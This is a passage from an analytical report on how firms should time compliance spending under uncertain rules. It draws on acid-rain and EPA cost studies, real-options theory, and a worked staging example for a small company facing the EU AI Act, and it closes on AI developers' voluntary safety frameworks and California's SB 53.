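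Innovation explains many of the overestimates of unit costs. Forecasters assumed that scrubbers would remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide, but scrubbers typically removed about 95%. When governments phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer, carmakers switched their air conditioners to a substitute that nobody could produce commercially in 1986. Lobbying may also contribute. If industry protests delay a rule, firms have more time to find cheaper methods, which makes the original forecast look worse.

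Regulators also change rules after they estimate the cost. An earlier study of 12 EPA rules found that the agency had made cost-saving changes to all 12 while writing them. Harrington and colleagues thought that agencies often failed to update their estimates, though their evidence was anecdotal. The 2021 cost estimate for the EU AI Act is also out of date, because lawmakers simplified the quality system for small firms in 2026.

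Companies object to cost forecasts that are too low but have no reason to object to ones that are too high, so low forecasts get corrected more often. Some regulators also deliberately estimate the highest plausible cost, because a low estimate could embarrass them or weaken the rule in court.

### Whether the forecasts are biased

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, argues that even if most forecasts are too high, it doesn't follow that the next one should be lower, because a few rules may turn out to be extremely expensive. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing €50 million and a 20% chance of costing €300 million. The average cost is €100 million, but a forecast of that amount will be too high four times out of five.

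Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost similarly makes unbiased forecasts look too high. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the correct forecast is 100. The ratio is 2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so it averages 1.33 even though the forecast has no bias.

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, then compared forecast costs with later costs for 18 rules from the US, Canada, the Netherlands and the UK. If forecasts are unbiased, a line fitted through these pairs should start at zero and have a slope of one. The fitted line started close to zero and had a slope of 0.95, so Simpson could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. However, the sample included only one EPA rule and was too small to rule out a moderate bias.

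Forecasts for individual rules ranged from a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost. The Munich company faces a single rule, the AI Act, so it needs a wide range in its budget even if regulators' forecasts are right on average.

Fraas and colleagues, two of whom work at the EPA, reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. They could compare the total cost with the forecast for only three rules. Two of those forecasts were too high, and the third, for the first years of the acid rain programme, was about right. Forecasts of unit costs were probably too high for four rules and too low for at least two, in some cases only for some of the firms. They drew no general conclusion about whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

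Their clearest finding is that firms complied with 10 of the 13 rules differently from how the EPA had expected. For example, the EPA thought that most car factories would meet a rule on paint fumes by installing equipment to clean the exhaust air. Manufacturers mostly changed the paint instead, which was much cheaper, and some negotiated one new formula with their supplier for all their plants.

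Forecasters can also be too optimistic about technology. The EPA expected fuel makers to produce large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste, but they never managed it at a commercial scale, which made the renewable fuel rule more expensive. A company that delays compliance work because it expects AI to make it cheaper takes a similar risk, though AI can already draft documents.

### Forecasts made by industry

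Companies' own forecasts tend to be higher than regulators'. Simpson's review covers several comparisons:

- The consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett examined five rules from the 1970s in 1980. Industry had overestimated the capital cost of four, and the EPA had overestimated three.
- Hart Hodges looked mainly at industry's forecasts for 12 environmental and workplace rules in 1997. All 12 were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost.
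- A 2002 study by Anderson and Sherwood of rules on fuels and vehicles found that the EPA's forecasts were closer to actual price changes than industry's.
- The Stockholm Environment Institute, also in 2002, found that the costs industry presented in negotiations were consistently higher than the actual ones.

Hodges's results probably overstate the gap between forecast and actual costs because, as Harrington and colleagues point out, some of the comparisons use a later forecast instead of a measured cost. Still, the studies agree that early forecasts tended to be too high. For acid rain, early industry estimates went as high as $1,500 a ton, about ten times the permit price in early 1999.

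Firms can overestimate compliance costs without meaning to mislead. An engineer who has to price a draft rule will probably quote equipment already on sale, because designing the cheapest solution to a rule that may change would waste time. The €600,000 that DIGITALEUROPE cited for a small AI company may be too high for this reason, and also because the group was lobbying. EPRI's $273 estimate, which utilities used for planning, was much more accurate than $1,500. Companies can get a more realistic figure from estimates that an industry made for its own use.

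### Investing before clean air and climate rules

Utilities also prepared early for the Clean Air Act of 1970. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses data on nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the United States. It finds evidence that utilities began to invest in cleaner plants after the weaker Clean Air Act of 1963, which they took as a sign of stricter rules to come. Plants that opened after 1963 adapted better when the government enforced the 1970 Act.

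NBER's *Electric Utilities Anticipated Clean Air Act Regulations* (2021), a summary of the research, reports that companies included pollution controls in their plans for new plants about a decade before the 1970 Act took effect. Changes are usually cheaper to make while a plant is still being designed. The Munich company could similarly add the AI Act's record-keeping and human oversight functions the next time it rebuilds its software. New plants also differ from old ones in other ways, so some of their advantage may not have come from preparing early.

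Early investment also makes a rule look cheaper than it is. A study that compares plants just before and just after 1970 treats what utilities had already spent to prepare as normal costs. Clay and colleagues found that such a study would substantially underestimate the Clean Air Act's effect on productivity. Anybody measuring the cost of the EU AI Act from December 2027 would also underestimate it if firms had prepared beforehand.

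Other plants acted only once a rule was final. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) estimated that printing and paper plants made important cuts in toxic emissions after the EPA published its final rules but before they took effect. Most websites waited until the last weeks before GDPR applied, but replacing factory equipment takes longer.

Some utilities invested because of a proposed rule. In December 2003 the EPA proposed a much stricter limit on sulphur dioxide for eastern states, and permit prices rose sharply from January 2004. Many plants installed scrubbers between 2006 and 2010. According to Chan and colleagues, some did so because they expected stricter limits, but about a third of the scrubbers were installed at plants that had to meet other rules for new or modified plants. A federal court struck down the resulting rule in 2008, then let it stand until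 the EPA could replace it. Utilities that had built scrubbers early could still use them because the replacement also limited sulphur dioxide.

Oil and gas companies responded to expected climate rules by investing less. In theory, a company that expects a carbon tax in five years could pump more oil now, while it can still sell it untaxed, an effect economists call the green paradox. Or it could stop drilling wells that would still be producing when the tax arrives.

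Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, tested this on 117 listed companies that produce about 40% of the world's oil. They measured how much each company's managers talked about climate policy in calls with investors, much as Chang and colleagues did for American rules. A typical company cut investment by about 3% when this measure rose by one standard deviation, and by about 4% when a measure of uncertainty about climate policy rose by the same amount. Climate policy reduced the industry's investment by 6.5% between 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and 2019.

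A simpler comparison with companies in other industries gives a fall of 22.6% after 2015, which Bogmans and colleagues treat as an upper limit because the growth of American shale oil also changed the industry's prospects at that time. Even the 6.5% estimate depends on managers' remarks reflecting policy and not, say, falling demand.

These companies were leaving a business they expected to become less profitable, as some makers of hiring software may do. They weren't complying early, because no rule yet required them to drill less. Outside the energy industry, companies invested 4.9% more for each standard deviation increase in how much they talked about climate policy, probably because some of them expected to sell cleaner products.

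### Whether strict rules can pay for themselves

The business economist Michael Porter suggested in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive. He and Claas van der Linde developed the argument in 1995, saying that rules push firms to look for better methods and that the savings can offset some or all of the cost of complying. Firms that face strict rules early would then have an advantage over foreign competitors that face them later.

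Critics ask why a company would need a law to make it do something profitable. The usual answer is that managers have limited time and don't look for every saving, so a rule forces them to examine parts of the business they had ignored.

Studies that measure costs after a rule takes effect support Porter's claim that regulation leads companies to innovate, as it did with scrubbers and car paints. They give less support to his claim that the resulting savings can cover the whole cost, which seems to happen rarely. Simpson cites a 1995 review of eight OSHA rules by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which suggested that firms may have ended up better off in two industries. Such cases are hard to interpret. Under the cotton dust rule, for example, textile companies reduced dust while modernising their factories in response to foreign competition.

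Factory accounts also allow a direct test. If Porter is right, a company that spends an extra dollar on pollution control should see its total costs rise by less than a dollar, or even fall. Harrington and colleagues report a 1998 study of 11 American industries in which total costs rose by about 80 cents, so firms recovered roughly a fifth of their spending. In a study of steel plants, total costs rose by as much as $12 for each dollar. Firms in neither study came close to recovering everything they spent.

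The claim that early movers gain an advantage is harder to test, because it depends on foreign governments adopting similar rules later. If they don't, the firms that complied first have paid for something their competitors never needed. Few countries have copied the EU's checks on AI products so far, so a European AI company has reason to expect this advantage only if its customers already ask for the compliance documents.

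### What carries over to AI rules

Companies complying with AI rules face a choice much like the one between scrubbers and coal. A three-year contract for compliance software is like a long coal contract, because the company has to keep paying even if the final standards make the software useless. Monthly terms may cost more but let the company stop. Retraining a model on new data is more like building a scrubber, since the company can't get the money back. Most other AI compliance spending goes on staff time. A company can't recover that money either, but it can spend it in small steps and stop at any point, whereas a utility had to build a whole scrubber.

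The biggest error in the acid rain forecasts came from missing a fall in rail freight prices, and changes outside the rules could make AI compliance budgets wrong too. For example, better AI models may make a technical file cheaper to write, whatever the standards require.

AI rules have no equivalent of the permit market. Illinois Power could cancel its scrubbers and buy permits, but the Munich company can't pay a competitor to comply on its behalf. It also can't save up extra compliance, so testing more thoroughly than the law requires in 2027 won't reduce what it must do in 2028. And it has no public price it could use to estimate what other companies expect to spend.

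Utilities preparing for sulphur dioxide limits knew more about their duties than AI companies do. The limits took effect in 1995 as planned, and a ton of sulphur dioxide means the same thing to everyone. The utilities mainly misjudged the cost of meeting a fixed target. Besides estimating costs, makers of hiring software have to guess what counts as "appropriate" accuracy. They also can't be sure when their rules will start, because the EU has already moved the date once. It moved the start of its deforestation law twice.

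Utilities had stronger reasons to prepare early than most AI companies do. They could pass the cost on to their customers, while the Munich company would have to raise its prices despite competition or accept a lower profit. Utilities also had to install monitors in their chimneys that reported emissions to the EPA, so the agency would know if a utility ran short of permits. Authorities have no such monitor for bias in a hiring tool. AI companies that doubt they will be inspected are therefore more likely to wait, as many websites did before GDPR, than to overinvest as the utilities did.

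## Deciding how much to do now and how much to leave

A utility that built a scrubber for the acid rain programme couldn't get its money back when permits turned out to be cheap. Firms preparing for AI rules take the same risk when they pay early for consultants, retraining or certificates. If they leave all the work until the rule is certain, they will probably pay more to do it in a hurry. The cheapest plan depends on how likely the rule is, how much more the work would cost if done late, and how much of the early spending would stay useful without the rule.

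### Why waiting can be worth money

The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by waiting until it knows more before spending money it cannot recover. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. The price of a widget is $100 today. Next year it will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

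A company that builds now pays $800 for income worth $1,100 on average, so it expects a profit of $300. A company that waits a year builds only if the price has risen. It then pays $800 for income worth $1,650, a profit of $850. The price has a 50% chance of rising and the profit comes a year later, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 850 / 1.1, or $386, today. That is $86 more than building now, because the company never builds a factory that would lose money at the lower price.

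By waiting, the company also loses a year of sales. If the factory cost less than $642, those lost sales would outweigh the risk of a bad investment, and the company should build at once. It should also build at once if the choice were now or never, since $300 is better than nothing.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found a general rule for projects whose value rises and falls unpredictably. A firm should invest only when the project's value, V, has reached a certain multiple of its cost, F:

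V = F × ε / (ε − 1)

Here ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ, where α is the expected yearly growth in the project's value, σ² is the variance of that growth and ρ is the discount rate. An example in the working paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982), has a variance of 0.02 (yearly swings of about 14%), no expected growth and a discount rate of 2%. Then ε(ε − 1) = 2, so ε is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project's value is expected to shrink by 5% a year, the firm has less reason to wait because delay reduces that value, so ε rises to about 6.3 and the firm should invest once the project is worth 1.19 times its cost.

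Some companies seem to behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined when Canadian copper mines added capacity and by how much. Its results fitted the option theory and rejected the usual rule of investing whenever expected benefits exceed costs. Chang and colleagues also cite McDonald and Siegel to explain why American firms cut investment while unusual rules were pending.

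The "twice the cost" result doesn't apply directly to compliance. The formula assumes that a firm can wait for ever, and McDonald and Siegel name an opportunity with a known end date as the important case they left out. Compliance is such a case because a rule has an application date. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, describe waiting as a way to get "better (but never complete) information", so a firm that waits for certainty may still be waiting when the duties start.

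### What waiting can cost

Little direct evidence exists on how much more it costs to comply late with AI rules, but hourly rates give a rough idea. In the figures Rinehart compared for California, an employee cost $56.40 an hour and an outside consultant $148. Suppose a firm that starts early can do all the work with its own staff, while one that starts late has to give 40% of the hours to consultants who work at the same speed. The late firm pays 0.6 + 0.4 × (148 / 56.40), or 1.65 times as much, a rush premium of 65%.

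Companies can't speed up some tasks by spending more. A company that didn't keep logs in 2026 can't create them in 2027. Bias tests are also hard to outsource at the last minute. The European Union allows providers to use data on ethnicity or health for these tests only if other data, including synthetic data, won't work. Providers may not pass the sensitive data to other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

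Other tasks depend on a supplier's timetable. If the Munich company builds its ranking tool on another firm's model, the two firms will need a written agreement on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. For hiring software, this duty starts on 2 December 2027, and breaches can lead to a fine from then. Some suppliers may refuse to help. If a supplier has clearly said its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, it does not have to hand over documents to a firm that does so anyway. The Munich company should read its suppliers' terms now, because replacing a model could take months.

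Outside assessors could also run short. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported in March 2026 that the testing company DEKRA had announced it was the first body authorised to assess sensitive biometric systems under the AI Act. At the time, the duties were due to start in August, so a maker that needed an assessor had about five months to get assessed and perhaps only one assessor to use. Nemko's *EU AI Act Notified Bodies* had warned of a bottleneck earlier, though Nemko sells assessments and so has a commercial interest in the warning.

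The July amendments let assessors already approved under other EU product laws check high-risk AI in products covered by those laws. According to the preamble, this power lasts for 18 months, until January 2028, and the assessors must apply for full status under the AI Act by 28 January. The duties for these products start on 2 August 2028, so a maker of medical devices that wants to use the temporary arrangement has to book an assessor well before then. The Munich company assesses its own software, so it doesn't need to book one.

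Customers may ask for proof of compliance before the law requires it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), for example, reminded leasing companies that AI that judges people's creditworthiness is high-risk. A lender that buys such a system will have its own duties from December 2027 and will need the supplier's documents before then. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, argues that authorities are asking for evidence too, and cites the agenda of a September meeting of the European AI Board, where national authorities coordinate. The agenda covered enforcement priorities and recent incidents. This is weaker evidence than a customer's request, because it doesn't show that any authority has asked a company for its file.

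### A worked example

Suppose a company with no quality system faces a proposed rule. All the figures are invented, although the cost of complying is close to the €351,500 that the Commission's 2021 amounts imply for a small firm starting from nothing. The company has three choices:

- Comply now for €400,000. If the rule never arrives, a quarter of the spending stays useful, so the company loses €300,000.
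- Wait. This costs nothing if the rule never arrives and €660,000 if it does, because the company has to rush.
- Stage the work. The company spends €80,000 now on the parts that take longest, and €400,000 later if the rule arrives. If it doesn't, a quarter of the €80,000 stays useful and the company loses €60,000.

The probability p that the rule arrives can be estimated with the method described earlier for proposed rules, which adjusts a base rate for signals. In thousands of euros, complying now costs 400 if the rule arrives and 300 if it doesn't, for an expected cost of 300 + 100p. Waiting costs 660 if the rule arrives and nothing if it doesn't, for an expected cost of 660p. Staging costs 480 if the rule arrives and 60 if it doesn't, for an expected cost of 60 + 420p.

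| Chance the rule arrives | Comply now | Wait | Stage | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €310,000 | €66,000 | €102,000 | Wait |
| 25% | €325,000 | €165,000 | €165,000 | Wait or stage |
| 50% | €350,000 | €330,000 | €270,000 | Stage |
| 75% | €375,000 | €495,000 | €375,000 | Stage or comply now |
| 90% | €390,000 | €594,000 | €438,000 | Comply now |

Compared with waiting, staging costs €60,000 more if the rule never arrives and saves €180,000 if it does, so the two break even when p is 60 / (60 + 180), or 0.25. Compared with complying now, staging saves €240,000 if the rule never arrives and costs €80,000 more if it does, so those two break even when p is 240 / (240 + 80), or 0.75. If the company could only comply now or wait, the threshold would be 300 / 560, or about 0.54.

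Staging is cheapest over such a wide range because the company can stop after the first stage. If it had to commit to both stages at the start, it would also risk losing €300,000 of the later €400,000, which would add €150,000 to the expected cost at a probability of 50%. *Real Options*, an essay on investment in telecommunications, gives a general equation in which a project's full value is the value of its expected cash flows plus the value of being able to change course.

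Near a threshold, the choices cost almost the same, so the company doesn't need a precise forecast. The Munich company put the chance that Brazil's hiring duties bind it by the end of 2028 at 30%. If its Brazilian costs had the same proportions as those in the example, the expected cost would be €186,000 for staging and €198,000 for waiting. A forecasting error is expensive only when it is large. A company that is 90% sure of a rule whose true chance is 10% pays €310,000, when waiting would have had an expected cost of €66,000.

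### Changing the assumptions

In the next table, staging is cheapest between the two middle figures.

| Assumption | Waiting is cheapest below | Complying now is cheapest above | Threshold if staging isn't possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 75% | 54% |
| Nothing salvageable | 31% | 80% | 61% |
| 50% salvageable | 18% | 67% | 43% |
| 75% salvageable | 10% | 50% | 28% |
| Rush premium of 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
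| Rush premium of 50% | 33% | 75% | 60% |
| Rush premium of 100% | 16% | 75% | 43% |

The last column comes from a formula. If s is the salvage share and r is the rush premium, complying now is cheaper than waiting when p is above (1 − s) / (1 + r − s). With a salvage share of 100%, the threshold is zero, which agrees with McDonald and Siegel's remark that waiting has no value if a firm can always recover what it spent. With no rush premium, the threshold is 100%, so a firm that could do the same work later at the same price should always wait.

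If the rush premium is 25% or less, staging is never the cheapest choice. It costs €80,000 more than complying now if the rule arrives, and late work isn't expensive enough to justify the difference. A company should therefore get a quote for urgent work before it designs a staged plan.

Staging also depends on hearing the news in time. Colorado's legislature passed its new law less than eight months before it was due to take effect. If the company needed a year for the later stage, it would have to rush part of it. If rushing raised the cost of that stage from €400,000 to €500,000, staging would be cheapest only at probabilities between 43% and 57%.

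Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, found that greater uncertainty reduces spending more on a staged programme than on a single investment, because the firm can stop the programme partway. A company that stages its compliance work may therefore keep postponing the next stage whenever the news is unclear. It can guard against this by deciding beforehand which event will start the next stage, such as a final vote or the publication of a standard.

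### What a postponement costs an early mover

A rule can also arrive late. Suppose a firm spent €400,000 to be ready on a certain date and lawmakers then postponed it by 16 months, as the EU did for hiring software. If the firm could have earned 8% a year on the money, paying 16 months later would have been equivalent to paying 400,000 / 1.08^(16/12), or about €361,000, at the start. The postponement therefore cost the firm about €39,000. A firm that had spent only €80,000 would have lost about €7,800.

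Running the new system may cost more than the lost time value. The Commission's consultants estimated that maintaining a quality system costs €71,400 a year, so complying 16 months early would add €95,200, unless the firm had its own reasons to keep the system going. The running cost and the lost time value are both much smaller than the €260,000 rush premium in the example, so the possibility of a delay alone is a weak reason to leave everything to the end.

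Pindyck argued that stable and credible policy may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives. By the same reasoning, each time lawmakers postpone a rule, firms have more reason to expect another delay and to put off preparing.

### Sorting the work by what would stay useful

The AI Act is already law, so the Munich company's p is much higher for Germany than for Brazil. If the company saw an 80% chance that the duties would apply on time and in roughly their present form, complying now would cost €380,000 in the example and staging would cost €396,000. Because these totals are so close, the company gains more by deciding task by task.

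The shares in the table are rough judgements, informed by what happened to similar work when the EU amended its Act and Colorado replaced its own. The last column gives the probability above which doing the task now is cheaper than waiting, using the formula above with a rush premium of 65%.

| Task | Salvage share | Do it now above | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of AI systems and what each one decides | 90% | 13% | Every version of the AI Act and both Colorado laws made it useful |
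| Logs, complaint records and records of training data | 80% | 24% | They help with faults and legal claims |
| Supplier agreements | 70% | 32% | Customers ask for much of the same information |
| Bias tests | 70% | 32% | Discrimination law already applies |
| Quality management procedures | 50% | 43% | They are useful for any product, but small firms may be able to simplify them |
| Technical file in its final layout | 30% | 52% | The content lasts longer than the format |
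| Legal opinions on vague terms, or retraining to meet a draft threshold | 20% | 55% | Guidance or a final standard may replace them |
| Outside certification against unfinished standards | 10% | 58% | The firm may need a new certificate |

The rush premium also varies by task. It is unlimited for logs, so a company should start keeping them however unlikely it thinks the law is. A certificate may cost only 10% more later. For this task, p is the chance that the final standard will match the draft, which is lower than the chance that the law will apply. With a salvage share of 10%, the company should wait, by the formula, unless p is above 90%.

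The technical file is a good example of why a firm should separate content from format. Small and medium-sized firms can give the required information in a simplified way, but only on a form that the Commission has to draw up. A firm can transfer test results and design records written now to any form, but it may have to rewrite a finished 100-page document. The Commission's voluntary template for the monitoring plan isn't due until September 2027, so the Munich company could collect complaints and error reports now and write the plan when the template appears.

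Compliance work can keep its value even when a product moves to a different law. The July amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk duties, but the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Makers can use the AI Act's standards to meet them. A machinery maker that has already done its risk assessment can probably keep most of it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the amendments as "more cosmetic than real". If that is right, firms that had prepared for the core duties can still use most of that work.

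### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as hedges

A firm can also organise its early work around a voluntary standard, hoping it will be useful whichever law is passed. The two best known are ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They were published in December 2023 and January 2023 respectively.

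ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it audits itself. A certification company can check whether a firm meets the standard and issue a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly audits. NIST's framework is free and groups the work into govern, map, measure and manage. NIST issues no certificate, so a customer has to rely on the firm's own claims or read its documents.

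ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not give a firm the legal presumption that it meets the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies wrote a separate quality management standard for the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation and its objectives, while the Act focuses on whether a particular product could harm people. A certified company with a hiring tool, for example, would still have to test the tool and write a technical file for it.

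Some American states have given these documents legal weight. Colorado's 2024 Act offered a defence to firms that found and fixed their own violations and followed either one, but the legislature replaced the Act before anybody could use the defence. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to firms that substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Following such guidance is useful to a firm that sells in Texas, but its legal value could disappear if the law changes, as happened in Colorado.

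In the worked example, suppose that following a voluntary standard raises the salvage share from 25% to 50%, and that the rule has a 50% chance of arriving. The expected cost of complying now falls by €50,000, but the expected cost of the staged plan falls by only €10,000, because less money is at risk. A company with a staged plan shouldn't pay for a certificate on these grounds alone. NIST's framework is a better starting point, because it is free and the company can stop using it at any time. ISO/IEC 42001 makes sense if customers ask for the certificate by name, which the company can check in its recent tenders.

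### Small firms, regulated buyers and many countries

A small firm should give more weight to the worst case than the averages suggest. Rushing would cost the Munich company up to €660,000, or 5.5% of its yearly sales, while staging limits the cost to €480,000. For a company with sales of €2 billion, €660,000 is only about 0.03% of sales. Small firms also gain more from the simplified forms, so they have more reason to put off the final paperwork. They should not weigh the cost of compliance against the €360,000 maximum fine alone, because authorities can also order a product off the market.

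Firms that sell to banks, insurers or public bodies should also count the profit that early proof of compliance could bring. Suppose a finished file gives the company a 50% chance of winning a contract that would bring €160,000 in profit, whether or not the rule arrives. That lowers the expected cost of complying now by €80,000, to 220 + 100p, and the threshold for doing so from 75% to 50%. The company should count only contracts that buyers have discussed, since a general belief that customers value compliance can be used to justify almost any budget.

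A firm that operates in many countries often needs to know the chance that at least one of them will require the work. If three countries each have a 30% chance of adopting a rule that needs the same risk file, and the outcomes are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. At 66%, the firm should stage the work on the shared file, but it should use 30% for anything specific to one country. Governments watch each other, so the outcomes are probably linked, which would put the true chance for the shared file between 30% and 66%.

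### Common errors

The most immediate error is to assume that the EU postponed the whole AI Act. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the July regulation suspended none of the duties that already applied. Clancy reported that, from August, banks still had to tell customers about their chatbots.

| Error | How it shows in a plan |
|---|---|
| Treating the postponement as total | Spending on AI rules starts in 2027, with nothing for chatbot notices or labels on AI content |
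| Treating compliance as one decision | One budget line, one date and no list of tasks |
| Waiting without a trigger | The plan says "monitor developments" but names no event or date that would start the work |
| Starting the later stage too late | The work takes 12 months and starts 8 months before the deadline |
| Counting money already spent | The plan justifies next year's budget by what the firm spent last year |
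| Confusing a voluntary certificate with legal compliance | An ISO certificate appears where the technical file should be |
| Relying on the exemption for systems already on sale | The compliance plan assumes an unchanged product while the product team has scheduled a redesign |
| Using one figure for each uncertain amount | The recommendation doesn't say at what probability or rush premium it would change |

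Firms can time their releases to use the exemption for existing systems. A company that has to rebuild its software anyway could release the new version before 2 December 2027 and keep selling it under the exemption, although some customers would still ask for proof of compliance.

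## Complying early in order to shape the rule

The worked example comparing complying now, waiting and complying in stages treated the chance that a rule arrives as fixed. That suits the Munich company, because an 80-person firm won't change a vote in Brazil. A large company, or an industry acting together, can influence that chance. Meng and Rode, for example, found that lobbying made the Waxman-Markey bill less likely to pass. Early compliance can also influence it, because lawmakers consider what firms already do when they decide whether to legislate and what to require.

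Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would cost an industry €100 million and has a 60% chance of passing. If companies adopt a voluntary code for €15 million and the chance falls to 40%, the expected cost of the law falls by €20 million, for a net saving of €5 million. But each company would prefer the others to pay. If ten equal firms share the cost of the code and one drops out, it saves €1.5 million and still benefits from the lower chance of a law.

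### Regulating themselves to forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled early compliance in "Self-Regulation and Social Welfare" (2000). Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Campaigners then decide whether to bear the cost of organising for a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule.

Suppose a law would bring the public €10 million in benefits and winning it would cost campaigners €3 million. If firms do nothing, the campaigners go ahead because the net gain is €7 million. If firms voluntarily deliver slightly more than €7 million of the benefits, a law would add less than €3 million, so the campaigners don't pursue it. The public gets about €7 million either way, after campaign costs. Firms gain if the voluntary work costs less than complying with the law and lobbying over it.

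In this model, self-regulation that forestalls a law leaves firms better off and the public no worse off. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation* magazine, 2003) adds that citizens who are still dissatisfied can use the resources they saved to press for a law. Firms should also self-regulate more when campaigners are well organised, because the threat of a law is greater.

The effect on the public depends on whether campaigners know what firms' voluntary work is worth. If firms deliver €1 million of benefits and campaigners believe they deliver €7 million, the public loses €6 million. In experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*), fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter environmental rules, most strongly when every company in an industry joined.

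### A leader that commits before the regulator

A company that expects a rule can also try to influence how strict it is. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a market with two firms, one selling a better product than the other, and a regulator that sets a minimum quality to maximise total welfare.

The leader earns more when its rival's product is much worse, because the two then compete less on price. In a simple version of such models, where an extra unit costs nothing to make, the leader charges

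2H(H − L) / (4H − L)

where H is its own quality and L is its rival's. If H is 100 and L is 40, the price is 33. If a minimum standard raises L to 60, the price falls to 24, and the leader's revenue falls by a quarter although more people buy. When the regulator moves first, as Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998), in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, explained, both firms improve their products and welfare rises, but industry profits fall.

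The outcome changes if the leader can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets the standard. Raising the weaker product's quality brings less benefit when the two products are already close, so a leader that commits to somewhat lower quality than it otherwise would gets a weaker standard, and welfare falls. Lutz and colleagues concluded that long delays between a mandate for new rules and the rules themselves are dangerous. The EU AI Act leaves more than three years between its adoption and the duties for hiring software, enough time for leading firms to settle on practices that the standards bodies then take as given.

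The model fits AI hiring tools better than it fits the most powerful AI systems. An employer may pay more for a less biased tool, but few customers pay a developer to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so a stricter safety rule wouldn't necessarily start a price war.

Some firms that comply early want a stricter rule. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its margins were low. In 1987 governments agreed to halve production by 1999. After new evidence of damage in March 1988, DuPont offered to stop production completely by 1999 and sped up its research into substitutes. By June 1990 governments had agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont, which had a lead in substitutes, gained the most. Lyon explains that its offer was more credible evidence to regulators that the change was affordable than a lobbyist's claim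 would have been. A strict rule that raises rivals' costs can still be good for the public, and Lyon thinks this one probably was.

### What voluntary pollution programmes achieved

The best-studied American programme is 33/50, which the EPA started in 1991 to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals to half their 1988 level by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. Releases fell by 47% during the programme, and the EPA announced that it had met the target a year early.

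In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) tested whether the programme caused the fall in emissions. They studied 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all signed up, compared those that had joined with those that hadn't, and found that joining made no difference to emissions. Another study of factories did find an effect, and part of the overall fall came from binding laws, including the phase-out of ozone-damaging gases.

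Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own code, fits the idea of forestalling a law more closely. The industry created it after the Bhopal gas disaster, when public trust had collapsed, and made it a condition of membership in the trade association, which limited free riding. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found that members' plants raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The code did not then require outside certification. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same economists estimated that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 by another method.

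Energy-saving programmes had small effects, most of them near 5% according to Morgenstern and Pizer in Resources (2007). Tax rebates and threats of regulation persuaded more firms to join but added little to what each firm did.

These comparisons could miss the benefit Maxwell and colleagues had in mind, because if the threat of a law makes every plant cut its pollution, members and non-members will look alike. The studies are better evidence of what joining a programme adds, which is usually little. Together with the experiments on voters and officials, they suggest that a voluntary code can reduce demand for a law without achieving much of what the law would.

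### Safety frameworks before the laws

Developers of the most powerful AI models wrote safety policies before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The policies describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what precautions it takes if it finds them.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics and industry experts to recommend another approach. When the group released its draft report, Anthropic commented that many of the recommendations already reflected industry practices that the company followed. SB 53 then wrote much of the group's final report into law. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill because it would "formalize practices" that the company and many other developers already followed.

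*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes the duties in enough detail to compare them with earlier practice.

| Duty under SB 53 | Before the law | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
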